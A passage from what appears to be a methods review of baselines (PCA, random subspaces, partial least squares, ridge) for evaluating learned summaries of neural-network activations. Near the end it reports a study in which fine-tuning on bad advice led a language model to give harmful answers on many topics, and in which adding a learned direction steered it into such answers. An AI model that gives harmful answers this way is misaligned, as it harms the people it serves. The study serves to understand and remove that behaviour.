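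In the earlier blocks, the nearest-neighbour and class-centre classifiers peaked at around 100 components. With more components, nearest neighbours got worse and class centres stayed flat, but the SVM kept improving up to the full state. The low-variance components therefore held information about the classes. The other two classifiers rely on distances, which low-variance components barely change, so they were unlikely to benefit from that information. The finding that about 100 components suffice therefore depends partly on the classifier. It also concerns predicting the image's class, and finding out which components the later blocks use would require a separate test.

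### Simple features take up more of the variance

The variance a feature explains may be a systematically biased measure of how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small feedforward network trained to report two features of the same binary input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network got both right on all held-out inputs, and a linear readout computed both answers from its second-to-last layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one about 5%. In the leading components, the states cluster clearly by the easy feature and show no clear sign of the hard one.

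The gap in variance between simple and hard features comes partly from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to come mostly from the many ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature. To compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", for example, it can use several different sets of intermediate boundaries. A large network may use many of these sets at once, which spreads the feature's variance over many directions.

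In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, as well as biases towards features that are more common in the data or occur at certain positions in a sequence. They note that autoencoders have the same problem, because squared reconstruction error also favours high-variance features.

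Large language models provide a less controlled example. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a linear probe on a model's activations could distinguish information from earlier and later stages of fine-tuning. The two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the same activations on the first two principal components. The first ten components held less than 30% of the variance. A PCA baseline with k = 64 might still have captured the difference, so the result mainly shows a limit of two-dimensional plots, a common use of PCA.

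A learned summary may therefore beat PCA at predicting a target simply because it found a low-variance direction. Almost any method that uses the target could find one, so PLS, covered in the next section, is the natural check.

### What a reconstruction term does to a learned summary

Many learned summaries have reconstruction in their training objective, and then they inherit PCA's preference for variance. Han, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics Without Reconstructing Microscopic States*, prove this for linear summaries. Their setting is physics, where a researcher compresses a detailed state, such as the positions of all particles, to predict an overall quantity such as density. They consider a summary trained on

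$$\lambda_{\text{cur}} \times (\text{error in the target}) + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \times (\text{error in the rebuilt state})$$

After a change of coordinates, the best summary consists of the top eigenvectors of a sum of two matrices. One gives more weight to directions that predict the target, and the other is λ_rec times the covariance matrix. The result would be PCA if the sum included only the covariance matrix.

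They illustrate the theorem with a state that has two uncorrelated coordinates, u and n. The target is c·u, and n is irrelevant. If the summary has room for only one number, training picks the irrelevant coordinate whenever

$$\lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\sigma_n^2 > (\lambda_{\text{cur}}\,c^2 + \lambda_{\text{rec}})\,\sigma_u^2$$

With both weights and c equal to 1, this happens when n has more than twice the variance of u. Reducing the reconstruction weight to 0.01 raises the threshold to 101 times the variance of u, which makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. A second slot in the summary would remove the competition here, and in general the competition matters most when k is small.

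Simply dropping the reconstruction term isn't always safe. Han and colleagues train summaries that must also predict their own next value, and they show that without the reconstruction term, training can reduce the error by shrinking all the summary values towards zero. They avoid this by alternating between training the summary and training its dynamics. In their experiments on epidemics, particle mixing and polymer stretching, the resulting summaries predicted the overall quantities substantially better than the alternatives.

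If a learned summary ties with PCA, its training objective is worth checking. A summary trained largely on reconstruction may have converged on the same subspace as PCA for reasons unrelated to the target.

### A few enormous activations

In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, usually at particular positions such as the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect on PCA in ten models. In the middle layers, the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The effective dimension can't exceed 1 divided by the square of the first component's share, so at 97% it is at most 1.06, however many dimensions the rest of the state occupies.

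The percentage of variance explained is nearly meaningless in a layer where the first principal component holds almost all the variance. If that component holds a share w₁ and a summary reconstructs it perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan found that their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

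PCA is less affected as a baseline for prediction, since the dominant direction takes up only one of the k components. That's a small loss at k = 64, but at k = 1 the whole baseline may be a marker for the first token. Leaving out the first position reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7%. A researcher therefore has to check whether this works for each model. Where it doesn't, they can remove the first component and report the variance outside it.

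### Standardising and the mix of inputs

*Standardising* means dividing each centred activation by its standard deviation, so that each has variance 1. Without it, variables with a small range have little influence on the components, as *A guide to inter-joint coordination characterization for discrete movements* notes for measurements of human movement. If two uncorrelated activations have variances of 100 and 1, the first component of ordinary PCA lies along the first activation and accounts for 99% of the total variance. After standardising, each activation accounts for half the variance, so PCA does not rank one above the other.

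Standardising the activations can reduce the influence of a few huge ones, but it also inflates those that are nearly constant and may contain little but noise. PCA's optimality result then applies to errors in the standardised units, so a learned linear summary can beat standardised PCA at rebuilding the original states. Directions that are perpendicular after standardising are generally not perpendicular before it, which matters for patching. Harley and colleagues standardised their activations, so their component counts might well differ for the raw ones. For a fair comparison, PCA and the learned summary should use the same version of the states.

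The principal components also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. If a fraction p of the sampled states belongs to a group whose mean is a distance D from the mean of the others, the gap between the groups adds p(1 − p)D² to the total variance. Suppose 99% of the states have a total variance of 100, and the remaining 1% lie 100 units away. The gap adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, which is about half of the total variance. The same formula applies to any mixture of two groups, such as code and prose or short and long texts, and the first component may just separate them.

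Averaging hidden states before applying PCA can remove variation that isn't of interest. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studies a model that plays many rounds of a game. PCA on all the individual states would have mixed differences between games, layers and conditions, so the experimenters averaged the activations over games for each combination of round, choice, reasoning level and layer. In the layer they examined, four components explained 61% to 64% of the variance in these averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between games, so this figure can't be compared with shares computed from individual states.

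### Axes and shapes that mislead

PCA uses only the mean and the covariance, so it can't distinguish datasets that share both. Dyer and Kording show that a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components.

Principal components also have to be perpendicular, and the factors behind the data often aren't. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a bank of image filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, and checked by eye whether the components matched these three attributes. PCA missed the angle with both three and six components. Independent component analysis (ICA), which doesn't require perpendicular directions, found all three. This is less damaging to PCA as a baseline than it sounds, because scikit-learn, the software they used,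 by default reduces the data to its leading principal components before it runs ICA. With the same number of components, both methods therefore span the same subspace. PCA kept the information about angle even though none of its components matched it, and a linear readout would score the same on either method's components.

States that form a path through time cause a subtler problem. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. In very many dimensions the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the similarity of two positions depends only on how many steps they share. The principal components of such a path are cosine waves. Over n steps, the position along component j is proportional to cos(πjt/n), and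 its share of the variance is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, which corresponds to an effective dimension of exactly 2.5. Plotted against each other, the two components form a parabola with a turning point in the middle. The path is pure noise in thousands of dimensions, but someone could easily mistake the parabola for low-dimensional structure with a change of phase halfway through. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean, as long as the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps.

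Oscillating components can also come from signals that don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording's commentary concerns a 2023 paper by Shinn, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows this for signals that are smooth in time or space and for signals that are shifted relative to each other. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for shifts. Suppose every neuron produces the same single bump z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and is early or late by a small amount τᵢ. Then

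$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i \tau_i\,z'(t)$$

Besides the bump itself, the data now contain its slope z′(t), which goes up and then down like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add further derivatives with more cycles. Methods designed to find rotations don't solve this, since Dyer and Kording cite a case in which jPCA found rotations where none existed.

A turning point found by PCA can still reflect a real change in the network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to network outputs over the course of training and finds a turning point, but treats it as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar inputs followed the same trend.

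Wave-like components can also inflate prediction scores. A few cosines can fit almost any slowly changing quantity, so PCA of a single trajectory may appear to predict a smooth target that has no connection to the states. Holding out random time steps won't expose this, because each one has close neighbours in the fitting data. The researcher has to hold out whole trajectories instead.

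## Partial least squares: a baseline that is told the target

Partial least squares (PLS) uses the target to choose its directions, so it is usually a stronger baseline than PCA for a learned summary trained on the same target. But it can fit pure noise almost perfectly, so it needs more care than PCA or a random subspace.

PLS goes back to work by Herman Wold in 1966. It spread through chemistry, where researchers often predict one property from many correlated measurements, and later reached genomics and neuroscience (Lu, Goodhill and Hu, 2026, *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*).

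### The algorithm for one target

Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the centred hidden states, and y the list of n centred target values. The standard algorithm is NIPALS (nonlinear iterative partial least squares):

1. Compute the direction w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖. Each entry of Xᵀy is n times the covariance between one activation and the target.
2. Compute the scores t = Xw, one number per state.
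3. Regress y on t. The slope is q = tᵀy / tᵀt.
4. Regress every activation on t as well, and subtract from X and y whatever t explains.
5. Go back to step 1 with the remainders, until there are k components.

Step 1 gives the direction of greatest covariance because the covariance between Xw and y is wᵀXᵀy/n, which is largest for a unit vector w when w points the same way as Xᵀy. The version in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (del Val, Berrendero and Suárez, 2023) subtracts only from X in step 4. The directions are the same because the remainder of X is uncorrelated with t.

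The four centred states from the PCA example are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with targets 1, −1, 1 and −1. Then Xᵀy = (8, 4), so the first direction is (2, 1)/√5. The scores are 4.02, −4.02, 0.45 and −0.45, the slope is 0.273, and the predictions are 1.10, −1.10, 0.12 and −0.12. These predictions have an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the first principal component. After step 4, what is left of each state lies along (1, −2), which becomes the second direction. Two components predict the target perfectly, as any two independent directions would here.

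When the target has two values, as in this example, the first PLS direction is the difference between the two class averages. The averages before centring are (12, 3) and (8, 1), and they differ by (4, 2). Researchers who use a "difference in means" direction as a probe are therefore using one-component PLS.

### Covariance favours variance

The direction (2, −1)/√5 would have predicted the target perfectly on its own. PLS didn't choose it because squared covariance is a product, as del Val and colleagues write it:

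$$\text{cov}(t, y)^2 = \text{var}(t)\,\times\,\text{corr}(t, y)^2\,\times\,\text{var}(y)$$

PCA maximises the first factor, and a least squares regression in effect maximises the second. PLS maximises their product:

| Direction | Variance | Squared correlation with target | Squared covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component, (1, 1)/√2 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| First PLS component, (2, 1)/√5 | 8.2 | 0.61 | 5.0 |
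| Perfect predictor, (2, −1)/√5 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.8 |

The second activation has the wrong sign in the first PLS direction. Its covariance with the target is positive only because it is positively correlated with the first activation. This is a good reason not to interpret the individual entries of a PLS direction.

### What k components span

Write C for the covariance matrix of the states and c = Xᵀy/n for their covariances with the target. The first k directions span the *Krylov space*

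$$\text{span}\{c,\; Cc,\; C^2c,\; \dots,\; C^{k-1}c\}$$

This is because step 4 subtracts a multiple of Xᵀt from Xᵀy, and Xᵀt = XᵀXw points along Cc. The second direction is therefore a combination of c and Cc, and each further round adds one more power of C. The directions w are perpendicular to each other, so a researcher can use them directly as the columns of U in patching or ablation.

The effect of these powers is easier to see along the principal components. Suppose the best linear readout has weight βⱼ along component j, whose variance is λⱼ. Then c has the entry λⱼβⱼ along that component, Cc has λⱼ²βⱼ, and so on. The first PLS direction thus overweights high-variance components, and later directions allow a correction. With k PLS components, the fitted readout multiplies each βⱼ by λⱼ times a polynomial of degree k − 1 in λⱼ. In ordinary least squares this factor is 1 for every component,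 and PLS with k components can match that at k different values of λ. PLS therefore reaches ordinary least squares once k equals the number of distinct eigenvalues among the principal components correlated with the target.

The network from the previous section has output 0.1a + 10b, where a has variance 100 and b has variance 1. Both variables have covariance 10 with the output (0.1 × 100 for a and 10 × 1 for b), so the first PLS direction weights them equally. Because a varies far more than b, this direction has an R² of only 0.04, hardly better than the 0.01 from PCA. But given enough data, two PLS components predict the output perfectly, even if the state also has hundreds of irrelevant directions with variances between 1 and 100. PCA would include b only after all of those directions.

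In a real sample the eigenvalues all differ slightly, so at moderate k PLS gets close to least squares but doesn't match it exactly. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki simulated a target from 300-dimensional word embeddings (vectors that represent words). The cosine between the PLS weights and the least squares weights rose from about 0.69 with one component to at least 0.98 with ten. Del Val and colleagues find that PLS regression works best when the eigenvalues form a few clusters, while regression on principal components works best when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

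The number of useful PLS components is therefore not a count of the variables that the network represents. PLS needs two components for the output 0.1a + 10b, even though this output is a single number that a single direction can predict.

### Several targets at once

A summary may be supposed to preserve several targets, such as all the logits of a language model (the scores it gives to each possible next token). Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, gives the usual criterion. Each component maximises the sum of its squared covariances with all the targets,

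$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{cov}(t, y_j)^2$$

and has to be uncorrelated with the earlier components. If Y is the n × m matrix of centred targets, the first direction is the leading left singular vector of XᵀY, which is also the leading eigenvector of XᵀYYᵀX. That matrix is only d × d, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is no obstacle. Prangle notes that the available algorithms use slightly different normalisation constraints and can give different results, so a study should say which one it used.

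The sum depends on the scale of the targets. A logit that varies twice as much as another counts four times as much, even if its token never has a significant probability. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it makes sense to subtract each input's average logit first. If the claim is about a single variable, such as the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, one-target PLS is the more relevant baseline.

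### Fitting noise

Shuffling the targets among the inputs leaves nothing to predict. With 100 states, a single principal component or random direction will then have an R² of about 0.01 on the data used for fitting. A single PLS component will have an R² of 0.98 if the states have 4,096 independent coordinates.

The reason is that Xᵀy is a sum over the states, each multiplied by its own target value. Up to a constant, the score of state i is

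$$h_i^\top \sum_j y_j h_j = y_i\,\|h_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} y_j\,h_i^\top h_j$$

If every coordinate and the target have variance 1, the first term is about d·yᵢ. It appears only because state i was itself part of the sum. The second term is noise with a variance of about nd. The in-sample R² is therefore roughly

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + nd} = \frac{1}{1 + n/d}$$

A new state was not part of the sum, so its score has no such first term, and the held-out R² is zero or below. A similar calculation gives its size. For d = 4096:

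| Number of states n | In-sample R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The held-out score at first gets worse as the dataset grows. With 100 states, the fitted slope is so small that the predictions barely differ from the mean, so they score only slightly worse than the mean would.

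Real activations are correlated, so the effective dimension (the participation ratio from the previous section) replaces d in the in-sample formula. With an effective dimension of 20, shuffled labels for 100 states would give an in-sample R² of roughly 0.17, still far above 0.01. The standard corrections for a regression with k predictors, such as adjusted R², don't help, because they assume that the choice of predictors didn't depend on the target.

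Adding components causes overfitting too. Lu and colleagues explain that, for a given k, PLS minimises the error on the fitting data within the Krylov space, so its held-out error typically falls at first and then rises towards that of least squares. *PLS* (2014) cites a proof by De Jong that adding a component never shortens the vector of regression weights. Stopping early therefore regularises the fit, and the researcher should choose k by cross-validation within the fitting data unless the claim already specifies it.

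### Small samples and the leading principal components

Even when there is something to predict, a small sample biases the first PLS direction. The estimated covariance between the target and principal component j has a sampling error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j\,\text{var}(y)}{n}}$$

The first partial least squares component weights each direction by its estimated covariance with the target. The sampling error in that estimate is proportional to the direction's standard deviation (assuming the direction and the target are weakly related), so the largest errors are along the directions with the most variance. Suppose the target equals the projection onto a direction with variance 1, and an unrelated direction has variance 100. Their true covariances with the target are 1 and 0. With 100 states, the estimate for the unrelated direction is typically off by 1, so that direction may get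 as much weight as the correct one. The held-out R² would then be about 0.01, because the unrelated direction has 100 times the variance. With 10,000 states, the typical error is 0.1, and the R² is still only about 0.5.

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, showed this bias in simulations with known true weights. They studied the form of PLS that relates two sets of variables, such as brain scans and behavioural measures, but the mechanism is similar. In small samples, the PLS weights were far from the true ones and strongly resembled the first principal component. They were also quite similar across samples, so a researcher could easily mistake them for a reliable finding. The weights from canonical correlation analysis, which maximises correlation instead of covariance, varied almost at random between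 small samples but were not biased towards the first component.

The typical brain-behaviour study in their survey had about five samples per variable, which was often too few. A hidden state with 4,096 activations would need more than 20,000 inputs to reach the same ratio.

The same pattern shows up in real data. In *Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information*, PLS gave correlations between brain and behaviour of about 0.15 to 0.20 in the training sample and 0 to 0.05 in the test sample. The PLS weights for behaviour correlated at about 0.80 with the first principal component of the behavioural data.

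A learned summary that beats PLS on a few hundred inputs may therefore have beaten little more than a noisy version of PCA. The problem is worse in language models with a few enormous activations. Standardising the hidden states should help. Scikit-learn's PLS regression standardises by default, so a study should report whether it used standardised or raw states.

### Testing whether the components predict anything

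A held-out R² of 0.03 could be a weak relation or luck. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki propose two tests for this. Both begin in the same way:

1. Split the inputs at random into two halves.
2. Find the first PLS direction on one half, and regress the target on its scores there.
3. Predict the target on the other half, and compute the correlation r between predictions and true values.
4. Convert r to z = arctanh(r), whose distribution is closer to normal.
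5. Repeat for J random splits.

The faster test compares the average z̄ with its standard error, using a correction by Nadeau and Bengio:

$$t = \frac{\bar{z}}{S\sqrt{1/J + n_2/n_1}}$$

Here S is the standard deviation of the z values, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. The splits reuse the same inputs, so their results are correlated. An ordinary t-test does not account for this and has only 1/J under the root. With 50 splits into equal halves, the corrected standard error is about seven times the ordinary one. On a set of near-infrared spectra, the ordinary test gave a significant result in 30% of trials where no relation existed.

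The slower test is a permutation test. It keeps the splits fixed, shuffles the targets, recomputes z̄, and repeats this B times. If m of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (m + 1)/(B + 1). If the inputs are independent draws, the test is exact, meaning that its false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen level. Hidden states at neighbouring positions of one text clearly aren't independent, so it is better to take one state per text. With a single component, a shuffle does not require fitting PLS again, because the held-out scores are a fixed linear function of the training targets up to scale.

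Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend the fast test when n is at least 25 and the *stable rank* of the standardised activations is at least 3. The stable rank is 1 divided by the first principal component's share of the variance, so a stable rank of at least 3 means that this component holds at most a third of the variance. They checked the rule on 25 kinds of data without any real relation, and it flagged every case in which the fast test's false-positive rate was off at the 5% or 10% level. In most of the flagged cases they show, the fast test rejected too rarely. With 10 inputs, for example, it rejected 0.4% of the time at the 5% level. At the 1% level it could also reject too often.

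Many language models would probably fail this check unless standardising spreads the variance more evenly. Delisle and Tan found that the first component held at least 70% of the variance in the middle layers they examined, which means a stable rank below 1.5. The permutation test is the safer choice for such models. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not try either test on deep network activations, but the argument for the permutation test doesn't depend on where the data come from.

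They test later components in order, each on the remainders from step 4 of NIPALS, and stop at the first that isn't significant. They prove that a version with a single split controls the overall false-positive rate, but they support the version with repeated splits only with simulations. A significant component can also improve prediction very little. When they predicted how pleasant people find English words, adding the third and fourth components raised the held-out R² only from 0.601 to 0.625, although the components' p-values were about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹.

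### Rotated components

PLS components are often hard to interpret, so researchers sometimes rotate them within their subspace until each axis involves only a few recognisable features. Rotation doesn't change the joint predictions, so any test based on them has the same result. If T holds the scores and Q is a rotation, the rotated scores are TQ, and regression on them gives the weights Qᵀb instead of b. The predictions are then TQQᵀb = Tb.

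The significance of the whole subspace is weak evidence about any single rotated axis. Suppose the first component predicts the target and the second is pure noise with the same variance. Rotating them by 45° gives the axes (t₁ + t₂)/√2 and (t₁ − t₂)/√2, each with half the R² of the first component. Someone who names both axes and tests them separately will find two significant "concepts", even though only the first component predicts the target.

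Lenartowicz and Plisiecki show this in a simulation where they knew the two directions behind the target. The second rotated axis had an absolute cosine of only 0.04 to 0.29 with the second true direction, yet a test of whether that axis predicted the target was significant in 80% to 100% of runs. A claim about what an axis means needs separate evidence, for example from new inputs that differ only in the supposed concept.

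### Stronger linear competitors

PLS is often the only baseline that uses the target, but it is not the strongest linear one. A linear readout of a single target uses only one direction of the hidden state, the vector of its weights. The least squares weights therefore give a summary with k = 1 that predicts as well as the full state on the fitting data, and no linear summary of any k can do better on that data.

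Least squares needs a lot of data, though. For 10,000 states with 4,096 independent coordinates and shuffled labels, its expected held-out R² is about −0.69, compared with −0.21 for one PLS component. With fewer states than activations it doesn't even have a unique solution. *Ridge regression* deals with this by adding a penalty μ on the squared length of the weight vector. Lu and colleagues describe these methods by the factor that each applies to the least squares weight along a principal component with variance λ:

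| Method | Factor |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 |
| Regression on principal components | 1 if kept, otherwise 0 |
| Ridge regression | λ / (λ + μ) |
| PLS with k components | λ × a polynomial of degree k − 1, fitted to the data |

In the four-state example, the first two states lie along the first principal component and the other two along the second, so the predictions of 1.10 and 0.12 are also the PLS factors. PLS inflates the first component by 10% and shrinks the second by 88%. Ridge regression with μ = 1 has factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The ridge weight vector, used as a summary with k = 1, gives an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.61 for one PLS component.

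Whether PLS or ridge regression does better on held-out data depends on the states and the target. In theory, ridge regression with the right penalty is optimal within this family when the target's weights don't favour high- or low-variance directions. In other cases the best factors can exceed 1 or rise and fall as λ increases, which PLS can imitate and ridge can't. Lu and colleagues also propose a method that searches the same Krylov space as PLS but minimises an estimate of the held-out error instead of the training error. It was more accurate than PLS in all of their simulations, by up to 63%, which shows that PLS doesn't make the best use of its own directions.

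With several targets, one direction is usually not enough, and *reduced-rank regression* is a natural alternative to PLS. It fits least squares to all the targets, applies PCA to the fitted values and keeps the k leading components. No other linear summary of size k has a lower total squared prediction error on the fitting data. It gives the same result as PLS if the states vary equally in all directions. Otherwise the two differ because PLS favors high-variance directions. Like least squares, reduced-rank regression overfits when data are scarce, and a ridge penalty reduces the overfitting.

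If a learned summary beats PLS at k = 1, a ridge regression probe might beat PLS too. Ridge takes little more computation than PLS, so there's seldom a good reason to leave it out.

### An earlier use for choosing summaries

Statisticians have tried PLS on a similar problem in approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). ABC estimates the parameters of a model that is easy to simulate but whose likelihood is too hard to compute. The researcher simulates data with many parameter values and keeps the values whose simulated data resemble the real data. Complete datasets almost never match closely, so the researcher has to compare a few summary statistics that are informative about the parameters.

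In 2009, Wegmann, Leuenberger and Excoffier proposed to use the leading PLS components of a larger set of candidate statistics, with the parameters as targets. Blum, Nunes and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparative Review of Dimension Reduction Methods in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, compared this with other methods on three problems. The table shows how much each method reduced the error when it estimated all parameters jointly, relative to a basic analysis with all the statistics:

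| Problem | All statistics, with regression adjustment | PLS components | Ridge regression | Regression predictions as summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population genetics (6 statistics) | 7% | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis (11 statistics) | 4% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Flaws in steel (113 statistics) | 39% | 11% | 32–39% | 60% |

PLS did best of these four on the smallest problem and by far the worst on the largest, where keeping all the statistics would have been better. Blum and colleagues suggest that a possible weakness of PLS is that it fits a single linear relation across all simulations, while ABC needs one that is accurate near the real data. Prangle adds that PLS has no theoretical support for use in ABC.

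The method in the last column fits a regression for each parameter and uses the predicted value as the summary, much like the k = 1 summary from least squares. It had an advantage in this comparison because its regressions also included the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the statistics (or of their logarithms, for the steel data).

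## A matched comparison, worked through with numbers

Suppose a hidden state has 100 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero. Four of them have variance 25 and the other 96 have variance 1. The total variance is 4 × 25 + 96 = 196, and the effective dimension is 196²/(4 × 25² + 96), or about 15. The target is one of the coordinates, without noise, and each summary may keep k = 4 numbers. The three baselines score very differently, and their ranking depends on which coordinate is the target.

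### PCA and random subspaces

For any linear summary of size 4, the R² values for the 100 coordinates add up to exactly 4, though how this total is split among the coordinates can vary. To show this, we can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all of them have variance 1. The summary's four numbers then correspond to a four-dimensional subspace of the rescaled space, and the R² for a coordinate is the squared length of the projection of that coordinate's unit vector onto the subspace. These squared lengths are the diagonal entries of a projection matrix, which add up to the dimension of the subspace, 4.

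PCA puts the whole total on the four high-variance coordinates, with an R² of 1 for each of them and 0 for the other 96. A nonlinear readout wouldn't help with those 96, because they are independent of what PCA kept.

A random subspace spreads the total more widely. Take a single random direction that has a share a of its squared length on the four high-variance coordinates. Its projection has variance 25a + (1 − a) = 1 + 24a, and the high-variance coordinates contribute

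$$\frac{25a}{1 + 24a}$$

of it. The average of a is 4/100, which would give 1/1.96, or 51%. But the curve bends downwards, so the average of this fraction over many draws is lower than its value at the average a. For a four-dimensional subspace the same calculation applies to four perpendicular directions, and the mean of the four fractions is the mean R² for the high-variance coordinates. The values of a vary a lot between directions, so the true average is only about 35 to 40%.

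The remaining total, roughly 2.5, is spread over the 96 low-variance coordinates, about 0.03 each. Their average can't exceed 0.04, the share of any coordinate's squared length that the subspace keeps.

### PLS and least squares

For a low-variance target, PLS has to find one coordinate among 100 from its covariances. The target's covariance with itself is 1. Its true covariance with every other coordinate is 0, but with n states the estimate has a variance of λ/n, where λ is the variance of that other coordinate. The first PLS direction uses these estimates as weights. Each irrelevant coordinate therefore adds about (λ/n) × λ = λ²/n to the variance of the score, and together they add (4 × 25² + 95)/n = 2,595/n. The target itself contributes 1, so

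$$R^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2595/n}$$

The formula gives an R² of 0.04 for 100 states, 0.28 for 1,000 and 0.79 for 10,000. Averaging R² itself over many samples gives slightly higher values, about 0.06, 0.34 and 0.81, because the formula uses the average amount of noise, which varies a lot between samples. For a high-variance target, the same reasoning gives 1/(1 + 3.2/n), which is 0.97 with 100 states.

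Four coordinates cause 2,500 of the 2,595 units of noise, and a second PLS component can cancel much of it. The second component adds the first direction multiplied by the covariance matrix (see the section on PLS). The multiplication leaves the weights on the low-variance coordinates unchanged and makes those on the high-variance coordinates 25 times larger. The difference between the two vectors therefore contains only the unwanted high-variance weights, multiplied by 24. Subtracting 1/24 of that difference from the first direction removes those weights.

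Only the errors on the other 95 low-variance coordinates remain, so the R² would rise to 1/(1 + 95/n), or 0.51, 0.91 and 0.99 for the three sample sizes. These figures assume the covariance matrix is known exactly, but PLS has to estimate it. With 100 states the real score would probably be well below 0.51, but with 1,000 or more the difference should be small.

Because the target has no noise, least squares recovers it exactly once n exceeds 100, when there are enough equations to determine all the weights. With noise of variance 0.1, least squares on 200 states would reach a held-out R² of about 0.82, compared with a best possible value of 0.91.

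| Summary | States used to find the directions | R², high-variance target | R², low-variance target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace, average | None | 0.35–0.40 | 0.03 |
| PCA | Many | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PLS, one component | 100 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| PLS, one component | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| PLS, one component | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Least squares | More than 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned summary that reads the coordinate | Depends on the method | 1.00 | 1.00 |

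Suppose a researcher trains a summary on 1,000 states and it learns to read the low-variance coordinate directly. It scores 1.00, against 0.28 for one PLS component, 0.03 for random subspaces and 0.00 for PCA. This is less impressive than it looks, because least squares gets the same score from the same data. With a high-variance target, the same summary would only tie with PCA.

### What has to match

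The comparison above is unfair to PLS, which had one component while the other summaries could have four numbers. With 1,000 states, two components would close most of the gap, and four would close more. Matching k is the easiest requirement, and researchers usually meet it for random subspaces and PCA.

Subspaces of equal dimension can capture different amounts of variance. In the example, a high-variance coordinate has variance 25, a random direction has 1.96 on average, and a low-variance coordinate has 1. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for a direction trained to predict annotated scores. In five sets of representations, this direction captured between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, more than any of 500 random directions, which averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. The higher variance is weak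 evidence about the scores, because fitting a direction to almost any target tends to raise the variance along it. In the example, the first PLS direction for shuffled labels would have a variance of about 12, six times that of a random direction.

The imbalance matters most in ablation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a language model that gives harmful answers on many topics after fine-tuning on bad advice about one. Removing a learned four-dimensional subspace at each of three layers throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of such answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. But four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space hold about 0.08% of a state's squared length, and the learned ones hold far more. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment therefore doesn't show whether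 these particular directions matter or whether removing any heavily used directions would have worked.

Drawing the random directions from the span of the leading components would make the comparison fairer, but this isn't always possible. In the example, the PCA subspace is the only four-dimensional subspace that captures 51% of the variance, so a random control that matched a learned summary of those four coordinates would be identical to PCA.

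When researchers add a vector to the state instead of removing something, they can match the size of the change by making the random vector as long as the learned one. Nadaf did this in a second experiment, on the model before any fine-tuning. With vectors 30% as long as a typical state, the learned direction produced harmful answers 45.4% of the time and the random one never did. Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model to very different degrees. At 50% of the typical length, adding the learned vector left 4.7% of answers coherent, compared with 86.9% for the random one.

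The opposite problem can also occur. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests whether sparse autoencoder features can suppress personal information, notes that a random direction probably leads away from the region where hidden states normally lie. It might therefore disrupt the model more than a learned direction for reasons unrelated to the target. As an additional control, the paper applies 20 other directions from the same autoencoder's dictionary, at the same positions and with the same lengths. If a learned direction's effect differs from those of both kinds of control, neither explanation alone accounts for the difference.

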